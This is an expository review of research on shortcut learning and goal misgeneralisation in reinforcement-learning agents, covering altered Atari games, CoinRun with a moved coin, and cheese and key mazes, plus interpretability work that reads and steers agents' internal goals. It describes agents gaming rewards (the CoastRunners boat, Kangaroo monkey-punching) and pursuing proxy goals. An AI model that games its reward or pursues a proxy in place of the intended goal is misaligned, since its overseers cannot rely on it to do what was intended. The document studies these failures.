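Delfosse and colleagues report that even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Nine of these are real falls in the score, but the loss in Bowling results from how their formula works. IMPALA's Bowling score rose from 45 to 62 when the team left only the top two pins in play. The formula first subtracts the score of random play, which was 63 in the ordinary game and 90 in the variation. IMPALA therefore went from 18 points below random to 28 below, which the formula counts as a loss of 57%.

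The comparison with people also has weak points. Everyone played the variation last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The players were beginners, who lost ordinary Pong by 15 points after less than half an hour of play. Someone who had played one version for 39 days might well have habits that fail on another. The team suggests something like this for Ms Pacman, where players may have learned a safe route through the original maze. But the argument depends only on the variations being no harder, and that is fairly clear without a study in the case of a road full of parked cars.

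A bigger problem is that the falls in score have different causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but an agent earns more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. When the monkeys are removed, the way up is safe, but an agent that has only learned to punch has no way to earn points. It fails because it learned to do what the game rewarded, like the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, and not because it followed a misleading cue.

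The remedies also differ. In Pong, deleting the opponent from the agent's inputs was enough. In Kangaroo, the 2024 team added a reward based on distance to the joey, and their SCoBots then completed the level.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

SCoBots are agents that receive some description of the objects on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues tested several other agents of this kind, all trained with PPO. Some received images showing only the objects on a blank background. Another received numbers giving each object's position, size and type.

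Colour changes hardly affected most of these agents, since their inputs leave colour out or make little use of it. SCoBots coped best with the variations overall and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But this stability comes partly from weak play. They averaged 21 points in Breakout, compared with 391 for the PPO pixel agents, so their scores had much less room to fall. Most changes to the rules or layout still sharply lowered the object-based agents' scores, and all of them scored 0 in Seaquest when the enemies were removed.

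The agent that received a list of numbers scored 19 in ordinary Pong but −20 against the lazy opponent, the worst result of all, even though its input included the ball's exact position. Agents that saw images without a background scored 18 or 19 in ordinary Pong and between 3 and 17 against the lazy opponent, depending on how the image represented the objects. Giving an agent clean information about the ball evidently does not make it use that information. When two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, training does little to favour the right one, and small details of how the agent receives them may determine which one it uses.

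### Misled or merely confused

A game that is easier for people can still put a network in situations unlike those in its training, which researchers call *out of distribution*. Even the lazy opponent creates such a situation, because every object on the screen appeared in training, but never with the ball at the top and the opponent waiting at the bottom. The agents may fail because they follow the opponent, or because the unusual combination disrupts the network in some other way.

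Several of the team's own results show how easily novelty alone can ruin an agent's performance. In Boxing, they turned the player red and changed nothing else. All six kinds of pixel agent fell from scores between 77 and 99 to slightly below zero, a collapse as complete as the one in Pong. In Space Invaders, shifting the shields by three pixels cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. People might not notice such a shift, and it removes no obvious cue.

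Novelty does not always lower an agent's score. When the team turned every brick in Breakout red, the DQN agents scored 144, compared with 123 before. Beylier and colleagues, by contrast, found that DQN agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The two teams used different agents and may have used different colours, so the effect of changing the bricks' colour probably depends on the colour and the agent.

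Freeway is the most puzzling case. When the team stopped all the cars in one arrangement, PPO's score fell from 31 to 8, but in another arrangement it rose to 39. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first arrangement and 11 in the second. If these agents had misunderstood the game in some general way, it should not matter so much where the cars stop. The agents may have learned to wait while a car is in front of them, which is sensible in moving traffic but would make them wait forever if a parked car were in the way.

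Delfosse and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a drop in performance in earlier experiments might have come from a poor ability to adapt rather than from a wrongly learned task, and say they therefore use simplified tasks. People keep their scores when a game gets easier, so an agent with the right skills should too. The researchers also treat dependence on colours and other surface details as a failing in itself, and define intelligence as the ability to adapt to such simplifications.

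That reply addresses difficulty but not novelty. Whether an agent is following the opponent's paddle or is confused by an unfamiliar situation hardly matters if the only question is whether agents adapt as people do, because in both cases they don't. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what an agent will do. An agent that follows the paddle will make the same mistake in a predictable direction, while a confused agent could do anything. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a short summary of the group's work, mentions that agents choose counterintuitive actions against the lazy opponent, which would fit either explanation.

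For Pong, an experimenter could separate them with tests that measure more than the final score:

- **Record where the agent goes.** Freeze the opponent at different heights and compare the agent's position with both the opponent's and the ball's. An agent that uses the shortcut should end up level with the frozen opponent.
- **Make an equally strange change that leaves the shortcut intact.** For example, move the opponent's paddle a little to the side but let it follow the ball as usual. If the agent copes with this and fails against the lazy opponent, strangeness alone is a poor explanation.
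- **Hide the ball and let the opponent follow it.** If the agent still returns a ball that it cannot see, it must be getting the ball's height from somewhere else.

The last test would be the most convincing if the agent passed, because the novelty of the screen could not help it locate an invisible ball. A failure would show little, since the agent might fail simply because a screen without a ball is unfamiliar.

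The evidence for the shortcut is fairly good for the 2024 SCoBots, because the decision tree showed what the agent was using and the agent then failed as expected when the opponent was hidden. The shortcut is also the most likely explanation for the pixel agents' results in Pong, but the scores alone do not establish it. In most of the other games, the drops in score show that the agents are fragile, but not what they had learned instead.

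### Overwriting memory or rewriting the game

Running these extra tests depends on how easily an experimenter can change the game. HackAtari leaves the original cartridge code running, so agents trained on the ordinary Atari games can play the altered ones directly. This let Delfosse and colleagues test agents that other groups had already trained and published. However, HackAtari can only change what is in the game's memory. It can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but it cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in memory.

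Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, took the other route and rewrote the games, as the makers of Toybox had done on a smaller scale. Their collection covers 45 games, written in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors. An experimenter can change a rule before the game starts or edit the state after each step. In Kangaroo, for instance, one can move the ladders, add a fourth ladder to each level or take away points for punching. The lazy opponent in Pong becomes an option that the experimenter names when creating the game:

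`env = jaxtari.make("pong", mods=["lazy_enemy"])`

The rewritten games also run fast. Training a PPO agent on pixels for 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average on one graphics processor, so it is practical to train many agents and compare them under many variations.

As with Toybox, the copies may differ from the originals. To check, Delfosse and colleagues had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare those rules with the code. Human experts then played the two versions side by side. This last step matters because manuals can be wrong, as Tosch and colleagues found with Breakout. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, the comparison showed a rule in the code missing from the compiled list. Reversing a floe's direction normally removes a block from the igloo, but not once the igloo is complete. The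 experts confirmed that the original game has the same rule.

The team trained PPO agents on 15 games in both versions and found similar learning curves. The agents also learned the same bad habits in both, for example in Kangaroo. The researchers warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain between the versions.

These small differences are enough to stop agents from moving between the two versions. The team describes trained networks as too brittle for that, so anyone who uses JAXtari has to train new agents. This weakens the argument from simplified tasks. If an agent can fail in a close copy of its own game, where all the useful cues are still present, then its failure in an altered game is weak evidence that the change removed a cue it relied on.

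New PPO agents trained on the rewritten games also scored lower under most of the changes, including simplifications and changes to how objects look, so the general pattern does not depend on HackAtari's method of overwriting memory. Delfosse and colleagues are more cautious about what these drops in score mean than the 2025 paper was. They warn that some changes alter the objective or the best way to play, and recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

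JAXtari's options for Pong include an opponent that moves at random and one that stands slightly to the side but still follows the ball. The lazy-opponent experiment needs the second as a control. No option hides the ball, but experimenters can write one that does.

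## CoinRun: telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Most of the agents that played the lazy opponent in Pong lost badly, but their scores did not show whether they were following the wrong paddle or were confused. These two failures are easier to tell apart in the platform game CoinRun, because an agent needs some skill to get anywhere in it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with saws, lava and moving monsters in between. The episode ends when the character touches a hazard, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

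A generator builds each CoinRun level from a number, so researchers can produce as many levels as they need, and an agent trained on enough of them cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same reward in every level, as "go to the goal" and "always move right" did in the five-cell corridor.

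Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished a wrong goal from a lack of skill by moving the coin. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper reports that this was consistent across ten random seeds, and describes similar failures in mazes with cheese or with keys and chests.

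The team calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The *intended goal* is the coin. The *behavioural goal*, which best describes what the agent does, is something like the right-hand end. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

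Unlike with the boat in CoastRunners, the fault did not lie in the reward. The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it misses the coin.

### Coins that an agent hits by accident

An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will collect some coins by accident, so this test needs a baseline for how often that happens. To get one, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if it treated the coin as invisible.

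They then measured two kinds of failure. If the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, they counted a capability failure. If it missed the coin but reached the end, they counted goal misgeneralisation. They measured goal misgeneralisation on levels with a moved coin, but capability failure on levels like those in training, so the low rate of capability failure does not show that agents stay competent once the coin has moved. Better evidence is that the agents kept reaching the end after the coin was moved.

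Even agents that had trained only with the coin at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralisation than the baseline. They may have been slightly drawn to the coin, or they may have died a little more often in the test levels. More deaths would lower the rate because an agent that dies on the way doesn't count as having misgeneralised.

The team also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin in a random place and the rest with it at the end. Randomising the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. One reader of an earlier version of the graph estimated that 2% had cut goal misgeneralisation to about a third. The reader also noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, and wondered whether these agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not yet mastered the alternative.

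Agents of the same kind can learn to go for the coin when it is placed randomly in 2% of training levels, which suggests that the original agents failed because their training was ambiguous. In ordinary training, an agent never loses reward by ignoring the coin. In the randomised levels it does, so training can favour a policy that goes for the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten training runs. They also used a more direct version of the invisible-coin test. They took agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested them with the coin moved, both when it was visible and when it was not. The agents earned nearly the same reward in both conditions. This comparison is hard to fault because the same agents, with the same ability to dodge monsters, play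 in both conditions.

A second remedy was to spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level. These coins were all still well to the right, yet the agents went on to find coins anywhere in a level. They therefore did not need to practise on coins in all the places where they would later meet them.

A baseline without the agent's other skills can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper from the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues compared a trained agent with a simple program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The agent collected 59.13% of moved coins and the program 55.50%. (These figures differ from those of Langosco and colleagues, who calculated their baseline differently.) The program makes no attempt to avoid hazards, so the agent may collect more coins only because it survives longer,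 not because it is weakly attracted to them. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausible, and they show an agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two useful measurements besides the return on levels where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior: the return on levels where they call for the same behavior, and the return each agent would have earned if the game had rewarded the proxy. An agent that does badly on the first of these three measurements and well on the other two is pursuing the proxy, while one that does badly on all three has lost its skill. In CoinRun, this would mean comparing how often an agent reaches the end of levels with a moved coin with how often it reaches the end of ordinary levels.

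### Through the wall

An agent that goes to the end of the level could have more than one behavioural goal. In every training level, the coin lay next to a tall wall, so the agent might be running to the right or running to the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues changed the rules so that the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If it had been inclined to stop even 3% of the time, the chance of it never stopping in 114 episodes would be only about one in 32.

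The same episodes showed that two parts of the agent were inconsistent with each other. PPO trains an *actor*, which is the policy, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, PPO makes the actor more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted. After training, only the actor affects play. In these agents, the actor and critic share most of their network and split near the end.

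In a typical episode with the passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor kept the agent moving right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "move to the wall", and that neither had learned "move to the coin".

The researchers also tested the critic on its own, using 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end wall, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is better evidence than their saliency maps of the critic, in which the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. As they acknowledge, those maps don't rule out that the coin also matters a little.

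The disagreement shows that inferring an agent's goal from its value estimates can give the wrong answer. The critic is the obvious place to look because it estimates how good a situation is. But in this experiment, an evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly predicted, every time, that the agent would stay by the wall.

The experiment is less informative about whether the actor has a goal at all. The actor never saw what lies beyond the wall during training, and it may have kept pressing right out of habit. When nothing is in the way, a habit of pressing right and a goal of getting as far right as possible would produce the same behavior.

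### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for this distinction, using a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018. The test takes a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and compares how probable it is under two hypotheses. The first is that it came from an agent, defined narrowly as something that acts to obtain some reward *R*. The second is that it came from a *device*, a fixed rule *d* that responds to its observations without pursuing a goal.

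The evaluator does not know which reward or which rule might be involved, so the test averages over all the candidates. Each gets a weight η that expresses how plausible it is before anyone has seen the trajectory:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = sum over all *R* of *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ given *R*) × η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = sum over all *d* of *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ given *d*) × η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

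A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, *p*<sub>agt</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>. If the policy meets both conditions, the evaluator can also rank the possible goals by *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ given *R*) × η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*), with higher values indicating better candidates.

The team calculated these quantities in a 20 by 20 gridworld, giving equal weight to every accessible cell as a possible goal. The hypothetical agents move towards their goal but act at random with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1. The devices detect only the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Each device has one fixed response to each kind, and random moves are treated the same way as for the agents.

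They applied the test to four kinds of trajectory. In the first, the goal is in its usual place and the policy takes the shortest path to it. In the second, the goal has moved, but the policy takes the shortest path to the old place. The third imitates a policy that has memorised one route. It starts somewhere unfamiliar and moves at random for up to 50 steps. If it reaches the route in that time, it follows it. In the fourth, the policy takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever the goal is.

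| Trajectory | Log of *p*<sub>agt</sub> | Log of *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The logs are negative because probabilities are less than 1, and a log closer to zero means a more probable trajectory. The paper prints negative logs, so its numbers are positive and smaller ones mean more probable trajectories. In the goal-misgeneralisation row, the logs differ by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. If they are natural logs, the trajectory is e<sup>15.9</sup>, or about 8 million, times more probable under the agent hypothesis. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−15.9</sup>), which is above 0.9999. The policy also earned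 no reward because it went to the wrong cell, so it meets both conditions for goal misgeneralisation. In the capability-failure row, the trajectory is more probable under the device hypothesis, but by a much smaller factor.

The table shows that the test sorts clear examples correctly. However, the researchers generated these trajectories from simple rules, not with a neural network, and designed the second and third kinds to be clear examples of each failure. They did not run the test on CoinRun, and they accept that it has little practical use in complex games, where sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. They also note that the division into agents and devices does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

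The result also depends on which devices the evaluator allows. A quarter of the devices in the gridworld move right whenever the cell ahead is empty, so they explain a straight run to the right very well. The CoinRun agent also times its jumps and avoids saws, but a rule that used more of the screen could do the same, and the agent's own network is a fixed rule from images to actions. Calling the agent goal-directed therefore means that a goal is the simpler description of its behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that the agent represents the goal internally.

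Shah and colleagues offer a definition that avoids these calculations. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the model to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise they would call the result a capability failure. They provisionally count a model as capable if a small amount of further tuning would make it do the task well.

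The experiment by Armstrong and colleagues gives some idea of whether CoinRun agents meet this condition. Their company's proprietary method inferred two possible rewards from unlabelled play in levels with moved coins, and a person chose between them. After training on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of its original training, the agent collected 71.7% of moved coins, compared with 59% for the standard agent. A little tuning therefore helps, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, which leaves some doubt about how well the original agent could go back for a coin or reach one in an awkward place.

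### Inside a CoinRun network

In 2020, before anyone had published the moved-coin experiments, Hilton and colleagues analysed the internals of a CoinRun network. They had trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps on ordinary levels. The network had no memory, so the game drew two small squares in the corner of each image to show the character's speed.

Their method splits the critic's estimate into contributions from different parts of the network:

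1. Choose a layer in the middle of the network and record its activations for one image.
2. Raise all these activations gradually from zero to their recorded values, and add up how much each one changes the critic's estimate along the way. The contributions add up to the total change in the estimate.
3. Repeat this for a few thousand images, and combine the contributions that tend to occur together into a small number of *features*.
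4. Look at the images in which each feature is strongest, and give it a name.

In the third of the network's five image-processing layers, many features corresponded to objects in the game. One responded to coins, one to saws and one to monsters moving left. Coins usually raised the critic's estimated chance of success, and hazards usually lowered it. The features also helped explain mistakes. In one episode, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the character as a saw.

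Up to this point, these were interpretations of the kind that Atrey and colleagues had criticised a year earlier. Hilton and colleagues then tested some of them with an activation intervention. If a feature corresponds to a direction *v* among the activations, editing the next layer's weights can remove the part of the activations along *v* and leave the rest unchanged. If the network uses that feature to detect saws, the edited agent should run into saws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the share of 10,000 levels that each agent failed because of each kind of hazard.

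| Network | Saws | Monsters moving left | Monsters moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving monster feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the effects predicted from the interpretation. Deaths from saws rose about 34-fold in the first edited network, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. Removing the left-moving monster feature also caused some deaths from monsters moving right, possibly because monsters can change direction. The first edit was only partly successful. The original agent failed far more often when saws were invisible (last row) than the edited agent did when they were visible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

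The team could find such features only in networks trained on many levels. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged which of each network's features made sense. On average, they accepted 20% of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The share of new levels that the networks completed also rose, from about 63% to 99%. These results led to the *diversity hypothesis* that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training situations are varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features represent objects.

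Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and the ratings justify their caution. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

### A coin feature in an agent that ignores coins

Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature that raised the critic's estimate, which seems to suggest that the agent values coins. This appears to conflict with the results of Langosco and colleagues, who studied different networks and found agents that run past coins and a critic whose estimate did not depend on them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the moved-coin experiments, reports that the network of Hilton and colleagues was also tested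 in levels with a moved coin. Like the agents trained for those experiments, it ran to the end of the level unless it hit the coin by accident.

Hilton and colleagues had already described how this could happen. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, its estimates in ordinary levels would be almost the same. A positive contribution from the coin therefore shows that the network can detect coins and that its critic uses them to predict success, but not that it would go after a coin somewhere else. The yellow-brown shape that the network mistook for a coin was also next to a wall.

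In terms of the diversity hypothesis, CoinRun varied the positions of saws and monsters, but not the position of the coin relative to the end of the level. As a result, coins never appeared on the left half of the screen in training, and the coin feature responded mostly on the right half. Once an agent has run past a moved coin, the coin is on the left half of its screen, which may be partly why agents don't turn back. Measuring behaviour alone would not have suggested this explanation.

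The internal analysis identified what the network could distinguish, and the edits confirmed that it used some of these distinctions to avoid hazards. Moving the coin showed where the agent would go when the coin was no longer at the end of the level. Even careful study of the network on ordinary levels could not have shown this, because the coin was always at the end of those levels.

The 2021 post tried to combine the two methods by applying the tools of Hilton and colleagues to levels with a moved coin. It found that the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Features extracted from these levels did not include a clean coin feature either, since several responded to coins but also to saws or coloured ground. The post called this part of the analysis somewhat inconclusive and relied more on one episode in which the critic's estimate rose far more for the right-hand wall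 than for the coin.

A commenter on the post agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the internal analysis. CoinRun has two versions, and only the original has the squares that show the character's speed. The network was trained on the original, but the levels with moved coins came from the other version. The analysis therefore changed both the coin's position and the speed display, and either change might have disturbed the features. The behavioural check on this network presumably had the same flaw, although running competently to the end without the speed display is, if anything, a harder test of the agent's skill.

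The commenter's second objection was that the authors had used the same altered levels both to choose features and to measure their importance. The method selects the features that contribute most. If coins contributed less in the altered levels, the coin feature might not be selected, and the network would appear to have no such feature. The commenter suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones. Even a real fall in the coin's contribution could mean either that the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place or that the later layers make less use of that response.

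The 2022 paper's evidence about the critic avoids these problems because it comes from the team's own agents and compares the critic's estimates with and without a coin, which does not require choosing features. However, it does not show what the actor does with the coin. To test that, an experimenter could remove the coin feature, as Hilton and colleagues did with the saw feature, and let the agent play both ordinary levels and levels with a moved coin. If the agent runs right regardless of the coin, removing the feature should barely change where it goes.

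## Mazes with cheese and keys: goals read from behaviour and from activations

In CoinRun, the evidence about agents' behaviour and about their internal features came mostly from different networks. Researchers have since studied both in a single network trained on a maze game. The game comes from Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels that also includes a version of CoinRun. The agent controls a mouse and sees the whole maze from above. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode.

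Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese always lay in the top-right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation rather than a capability failure, because an agent has to solve an unfamiliar maze to reach the corner.

The team also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the corner, and varied the side of that region from 1 to 16 cells. With a side longer than 1, the corner is an imperfect proxy because the cheese is often a few steps away from it. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that with a small region, the position of the cheese matters only at the end of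 the journey, so an agent can head for the corner most of the way and lose almost nothing.

### Predicting cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

The researchers began with the agent's behaviour. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually run together at first and then split at a *decision square*, where the agent has to choose. The cheese then lies down a different branch from the corner, so an agent heading for the corner won't run into it by accident, the way CoinRun agents often ran into the coin.

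The team sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239, so it clearly did not ignore cheese, even where training had never put any. In most of the other mazes it presumably headed for the corner, though the team notes that it sometimes reached neither the corner nor the cheese.

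They then tried to predict the outcome from the maze's layout using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. The baseline was to always predict "cheese".

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% |
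| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% |
| Straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese | 77.3% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Together, the three distances raised the accuracy of the predictions from 71.4% to 82.4%. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or far from the decision square. Distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

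Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different conditions. They also claim that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects whether the agent pursues it, even when the number of steps is the same. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that weighed only the number of steps, so they suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

The evidence for that second claim is thin. They describe the direction of the effect as stable, but the published coefficient changes sign, from −0.516 in the regression on three measurements to 0.523 in the regression on six. They also ran the three-measurement regression on 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all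 13.

These 13 networks had trained with regions 3 to 15 squares wide. The team left out the two networks trained with regions 1 and 2 squares wide because they never went for cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that lines up roughly with the maze, so a high activation in the upper left of the grid reflects something in the upper left of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose activations were high where the cheese was.

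A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the agent's moves, so they tested these eleven with an activation intervention:

1. Run the network on a maze and note its most probable move at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze with different walls, and record the eleven channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but replace its eleven channels with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the most probable move has changed.

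If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when both mazes have the cheese in the same place. When the second maze has it somewhere else, the agent should act as if the cheese were in that position. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11% when they matched.

The channels influence the agent's choice, mostly through the position of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they also carry something else, whose effect looks larger in a second measurement in the paper's appendix. The team averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place, so about 70% of the change remained even when the cheese had not moved. Replacing eleven other channels,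 chosen at random, gave changes of 0.54% and 0.60%.

Mini and colleagues concede that these figures are weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. The average also includes many squares where the cheese does not change the right move, which makes the measured effect smaller. The figures for decision squares are more relevant to the choice between cheese and corner, but the team reports the comparison with random channels only for the averages.

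### Moving the target by hand

In one experiment, the team changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They picked a spot in the maze and set the corresponding activation in channel 55, a cheese channel, to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. In many cases the mouse then walked to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and scored the direct route to it. If the agent takes the correct moves along a route of *t* steps with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>t</sub>, the score is

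(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

A route's score is the geometric mean of its step probabilities, so long routes do not score badly just for being long. For example, if a route has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the score is the cube root of that, about 0.71.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. In the three-step example, the agent follows the whole route only 36% of the time, despite the score of 0.71. On a 20-step route with a score of 0.695, it would do so less than 0.1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

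The edits worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner and were less reliable farther from it and in larger mazes. Similarly, the unedited agent often ignored cheese far from the corner. Putting real cheese on a square drew the agent there more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore also use the cheese's position in ways that the eleven channels do not cover.

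A second kind of edit used a "cheese vector", which the team computed by taking the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect.

They made a "top-right vector" in the same way, by comparing a maze with a version of it whose open squares reached higher into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. If the vectors simply strengthened or weakened a desire, both adding and subtracting them should work.

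Mini and colleagues offer a better explanation for the cheese vector, that subtracting it hides the cheese from the agent. In two of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector made the agent behave just as it would in a maze without cheese, but in a third it did not. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the vector marks cheese at a particular place rather than a general interest in cheese, which should not depend on where the cheese is.

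### More keys than chests

In the cheese maze, the agent goes to a place where the reward used to be. An agent can also learn to pursue something that was once a necessary step towards the reward, as Langosco and colleagues showed with a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

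The trained agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent tried to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen, until the episode ended. The team describes the agent's behavioural goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured this goal because an agent comes across keys more often than it earns reward.

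The agent seems to have learned to approach anything that looks like a key. The most telling evidence is that it tries to pick up the displayed keys, which it already has. Caution might explain why an agent would overvalue spare keys, but it wouldn't explain this behaviour.

The team adapted this game from another Procgen game, Heist, in which the player must collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and open the matching locks to reach a gem. A later forum post examined the internals of a smaller network trained on Heist. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and either a key or the gem in each arm, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

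The analysis found that the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, whereas Mini and colleagues had found separate channels for cheese. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer was enough to redirect the agent. With 4.8 added to the last convolutional layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time, and with 5.8 subtracted, it took the red key first 52% of the time. Steering the agent to the gem was much harder. The best rate was 50%, from a change to the first layer, and the same kind of change to the last convolutional layer reached only 3%.

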